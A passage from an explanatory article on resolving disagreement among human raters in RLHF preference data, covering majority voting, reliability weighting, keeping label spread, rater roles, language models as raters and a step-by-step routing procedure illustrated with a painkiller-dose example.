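so a majority flags the fault only 16% of the time. The chance that at least one rater notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Hiring more raters makes the majority worse. With 15 of them, it flags the fault 5% of the time.

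Voting helps when each rater is more likely than not to catch the fault. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Each specialist caught between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases, while their majority vote caught 88%. Three independent raters who each catch 78% would do about as well by majority vote.

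Rejecting every answer that any rater flags would reject too many sound ones. If each of five raters also flags 5% of sound answers by mistake, 23% of sound answers will get at least one flag, compared with about 0.1% that a majority will flag. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 answers, 50 of which have a hidden fault.

| Raters who flag the answer | Faulty answers | Sound answers | Share that are faulty |
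|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 735 | 1% |
| One | 18 | 193 | 9% |
| Two | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| Three or more | 8 | 1 | 88% |

When only one rater flags an answer, the flag is wrong more than nine times out of ten. But one is also the most common number of flags on a faulty answer, so a single flag should trigger a check rather than decide the outcome. Checking every flagged answer would take about 260 checks and could catch 42 of the 50 faulty answers, while a majority vote catches 8.

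These figures assume the raters' misses are independent. If half the faults are fairly easy to notice (each rater has a 50% chance) and half are very hard (10%), the average is still 30%, but the chance that at least one rater flags a fault falls from 83% to 69%.

### What a second look corrects

Breast screening programs already treat lone flags this way. In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus review decides whom to call back. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 examinations, in which screening found 3,024 cancers. For 697 of these (23%), only one reader had flagged the mammogram, so a rule requiring two flags would have missed them. Still, only 8% of the women called back after a lone flag had cancer, compared with 21% of those called back after two flags.

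The British figures are similar. In *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), Robinson and Johnston report that one screening unit reviewed the cases of 815 women whose readers had disagreed. It called back 312, and 40 of them had cancer.

A review can also dismiss a correct flag. Another 911 women in the Norwegian data developed cancer between screenings. At least one reader had flagged 117 of them, but the review had not called them back. Neither reader had flagged 735 of the others, so no rule for handling disagreement could have helped them. Some of these cancers may not have been visible yet.

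Reviewing cases again can resolve several causes of disagreement at once. In a study by Krause and colleagues, specialists discussed every disagreement until they settled on a grade. A separate panel of three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and one of the specialists looked for the reason whenever that panel's majority differed from the agreed grade. The most common reason was that the ophthalmologists had missed tiny bulges in blood vessels (36%). Others were marks from dust or the lens (20%) and disputes over whether a spot was a bulge or a bleed (16%). The specialists also found that they had been drawing the boundaries between grades differently, so they agreed on more precise definitions. However, the study treats the agreed grade as correct, so it can't show how often discussion led the specialists to a wrong grade.

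Leaving out this step can distort the labels and also lead a developer to reject a useful AI checker. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical chatbot answers, the first raters unanimously found an error in only six of 1,741 passages. GPT-5's reports of errors seemed to be right just 2% of the time when measured against the unanimous labels, but 90% of the time when the labels included the doctors' later verdicts. GPT-5's comments may have swayed some of the doctors, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

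### Weighting raters by reliability

Reliability weighting keeps every vote but counts some more than others. It suits raters who differ in skill or effort, provided the developer measures reliability against known answers. Agreement with other raters is a poor substitute. If Paul notices every hidden fault and four colleagues each notice 30%, they will outvote him on 65% of the faulty answers, lowering his reliability score.

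One well-known method, Crowd-BT, adds a reliability w to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater picks A) = w × P(A is better) + (1 − w) × P(B is better).

A weight of 1 means the developer trusts the rater fully. At 0.5, her vote has no effect. Below 0.5, the model treats her votes as more often reversed than not. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes Crowd-BT as a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one with all the scores reversed, and offers its own method for learning scores and reliability together. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) explains that Crowd-BT can correct the votes of malicious raters who systematically reverse their answers.

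The same feature could give Ruth a badly wrong weight. Suppose she mostly rates medical answers and keeps choosing frank ones that the model gives only a 10% chance of being better. With a weight of 1, the model gives each of those votes a probability of 10%, and with a weight of 0, it gives them 90%. Training will therefore push her weight towards 0, and each vote she casts for a frank answer will then count as evidence against that answer.

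*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own weight, which suits missed evidence better. The developer could set Ines's weight to 0.5 on the pair where she never reached the dose and leave her other votes unchanged. But if the weights depend only on how well each vote agrees with the others, Paul's lone vote may lose influence instead.

Another approach estimates what the rater knew. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modeling raters' beliefs about what an AI did, so that developers can infer their values more reliably from their feedback. Ines believed that answer A contained no unsafe dose, so her vote for A reveals nothing about whether she would tolerate one. Ruth knew about the dose, so her vote is evidence of what she would tolerate. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, *Scalable Oversight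 by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* found that allowing for their limits produced reward models that gave more weight to factual accuracy. This approach is probably the best argument for correcting votes, because it accounts for raters' mistakes without dismissing their values. But it depends on getting their beliefs right, and a developer who wrongly assumes that Ruth missed the dose will override her opinion.

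Some developers remove unreliable raters. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets that label raters who failed quality checks as spammers. One has safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other has survey answers from 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers. The researchers scored raters with three common methods and removed the lowest scorers.

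The filtering methods often removed people with unusual opinions instead of spammers. Most spammers gave labels that looked like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. On the survey, no amount of filtering separated spammers from honest workers better than removing nobody. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters based on their labels.

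### Keeping the disagreement

If the remaining disagreement reflects values, a developer can keep it. The simplest way is to train a model on the spread of labels, so that a two-to-one split becomes a target of 67% and 33%. A more elaborate way is to give the model a separate output for each rater.

Muhumuza and colleagues compared both methods with majority labels on HateXplain, the hate speech dataset. Their third model had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

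| Measure | Majority label | Spread of labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on posts disputed between "offensive" and "hate speech" | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Separate outputs made the model less accurate on disputed posts but also less overconfident when it was wrong. The lower accuracy is hard to interpret because each post has only one "correct" label, so a model that sided with a thoughtful minority would score lower. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the outputs brings back the pooling that the method was supposed to avoid. Averaging also automatically lowers confidence when the outputs differ. The researchers didn't test jury learning, in which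 a developer chooses whose predicted judgments count and in what proportion, because HateXplain has no information about raters' backgrounds.

Xu and colleagues value such variation for its own sake and would keep it even if it never improved accuracy. They recommend recruiting raters as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and publishing each person's labels. When a system needs a single answer, they suggest copying courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the judges' dissents.

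Their argument applies only to genuine differences, and they agree that developers should reduce errors through better training, clearer guidelines and better interfaces. If errors remain, a separate output that predicts Ines's votes would reproduce her habit of missing faults near the end of an answer.

A pipeline also needs more raters per item to estimate the opinion of a smaller group. Simulations for *NUTMEG* (2025), a method for separating spam from real disagreement between groups, showed this pattern. If a group makes up 10% of the raters, a random panel of five has a 41% chance of including at least one member, and a panel of 15 has a 79% chance.

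### When can a rater be mistaken?

Whether a dissenting rater is wrong depends partly on why the developer asked for the rating. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, they apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to review. In the evidence role, they help the developer learn a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority role, they help decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

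| Role | When a rater is mistaken | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Her label differs from what the developer would decide | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about facts | Her label conflicts with the facts | A single verdict can be justified |
| Evidence about a community's views | Disagreeing with other raters is no sign of a mistake | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | Disagreeing with the developer or other raters is no sign of a mistake | By a fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point |

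Coyne recommends breaking a rating task into separate questions and choosing a role for each. Coyne gives the correctness of a medication dose as an example of a factual question, so the developer should ask people with relevant knowledge. Coyne favors the extension role for a chatbot's tone, since a company has a right to decide how its product talks, and the authority role for political controversies.

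A developer who mixes roles can defeat the purpose of each. Recruiting a representative panel makes little sense if the company then removes members for disagreeing with it. A company that does this may also appear to share responsibility with the public while keeping control. Vague instructions cause trouble too. OpenAI told the raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves raters unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinions.

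Coyne's advice to reach a single verdict on factual questions needs a qualification. It rests partly on Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows. The theorem requires each voter to be right more often than wrong, which isn't the case when only 30% of raters notice a fault.

Authority doesn't protect against missed evidence either. Even if Ines belonged to a representative panel with the right to choose between the answers, she could be mistaken about what answer A recommended. Coyne compares panels that combine evidence and authority to juries, which hear the evidence before they vote. A panel should have the same chance. Ruth, as one hired rater, has no special authority in Coyne's view. Her dissent doesn't oblige the developer to change anything, but it raises a question that somebody with authority should answer.

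Written guidelines help show which disagreements need a policy decision. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes rules for sorting the errors of language models that label documents. If the guidelines clearly support the reference label, the model made an error. If the guidelines are incomplete or contradictory, someone should revise them. If they lack the criterion needed to decide the case, the problem is "substantive", and clearer wording of the existing rules won't solve it. If the reference label is itself inconsistent or poorly supported, the developer should record the problem instead of rewriting the guidelines to match. The same rules would work for human raters, once the developer has checked that the raters saw the evidence.

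### Two ways to misread a split

A developer who treats missed evidence as a difference in values will train the reward model to predict that some people accept the hidden fault. In the earlier example of ten raters, seven missed the unsafe dose and two chose B. A model trained on the spread of labels will predict that 80% of people prefer A, even though two of the three raters who knew about the dose preferred B. If the developer then builds a system that caters to different tastes, it may give the unsafe dose to everyone whose votes resemble those of the seven raters who missed it.

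The opposite mistake is to treat a difference in values as missed evidence and keep asking dissenters to look again. Suppose 20% of raters share Ruth's view, and each has a 20% chance of giving in to any request to reconsider. After three rounds, about half of them have given in, and the recorded minority has shrunk from 20% to about 10%, although nobody has learned anything about the dose. The developer may take the growing agreement as proof that the dissenters were careless, and raters who need the work may stop dissenting.

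Asking raters once, in neutral terms, to look again limits both risks. It gives people like Ines a chance to correct an oversight and puts little pressure on people like Ruth, especially if everyone gets the same request. The developer should do this before deciding whose values count, because until then it isn't clear what each rater's values imply.

### Models as raters

Language models are attractive tie-breakers because they can read every word of an answer at low cost, but their agreement with human labels can be misleading when the humans disagree. If three people score a piece of work 1, 3 and 5, the usual summary is the median, 3. A model that also gives it a 3 matches the summary but agrees with only one of the three people.

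*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. The researchers grouped items by how well people agreed, then compared each model with a person left out of the pooled label.

On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to do better than people. Its agreement with the pooled ratings of how well a summary covered the code was 0.41 to 0.45 on Krippendorff's scale, while people's agreement with one another was close to zero. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the model's place and used the other two raters to pick out the disputed summaries. The human led by 0.39 to 0.48, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. So the apparent advantage came from choosing summaries on which the comparison raters disagreed, and almost any competent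 outsider would have shown it.

Models also did worse than people on items where people agreed. On summaries that all three people had scored identically, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached only 0.52 to 0.68 on the same measure. This comparison favors the people, because the researchers picked summaries on which those three agreed. But in a fairer test on descriptions of code changes, GPT-4 did significantly worse than a person who had played no part in picking the items. Newer models may do better.

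He et al. recommend keeping human review for contested items. A model is more useful for finding possible faults, as GPT-5 did in the medical study, because a person can check each one. Five runs of the same model are likely to miss many of the same things, so they aren't equivalent to five independent raters.

### A routing procedure

A developer can combine these responses by starting with the check that requires the least effort and moving to the next only if the disagreement remains. The steps below show how this would work for the two painkiller answers.

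1. **Look at the existing records.** The developer compares the raters' comments and, if available, their reading records. If nobody has pointed to a fault and the preferences are weak, as with two harmless poems, the developer keeps the spread of labels and stops. Here Paul has flagged a dangerous dose, so the developer keeps the pair out of training for now.

2. **Check the flag.** A person or a model looks up the official maximum dose, and a person confirms that the answer exceeds it. "Answer A recommends an unsafe dose" now becomes a factual label of its own, and no vote can overturn it. If Paul had misread the number, the developer would correct him and the process could end here.

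3. **Ask the raters again, once.** All three see the dose and the official maximum and vote again in private. Suppose Ines switches to B and Ruth stays with A. The vote is now two to one for B, and Ruth's dissent no longer looks like an oversight.

4. **Consult the guidelines.** If they already state that an answer with an unsafe dose can't win, Ruth has misapplied the policy, however reasonable her view. If the wording is unclear, the developer revises it and asks the raters to apply the new version. If the guidelines don't cover the conflict between frankness and safety, more votes from the same three people won't settle it.

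5. **Refer the question to whoever sets the policy.** The company can decide for itself and take responsibility, or it can consult a representative panel that has seen the same evidence. Either way, the decision should cover all similar cases, because this is the most expensive step. The developer trains on the result and keeps Ruth's dissent on record. The policy team might also ask for a third answer that is as frank as A but gives a safe dose, which both Paul and Ruth might prefer.

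The early steps take little time compared with the original labeling. If each label takes three minutes, five raters need 250 hours in total for 1,000 answers. Checking the 260 or so answers with at least one flag, at two minutes each, adds about nine hours. The eight faulty answers that nobody flagged would still get through. A random audit of 100 unflagged answers would find only about one of them, so the developer also needs to plant faults to estimate how many the raters miss.
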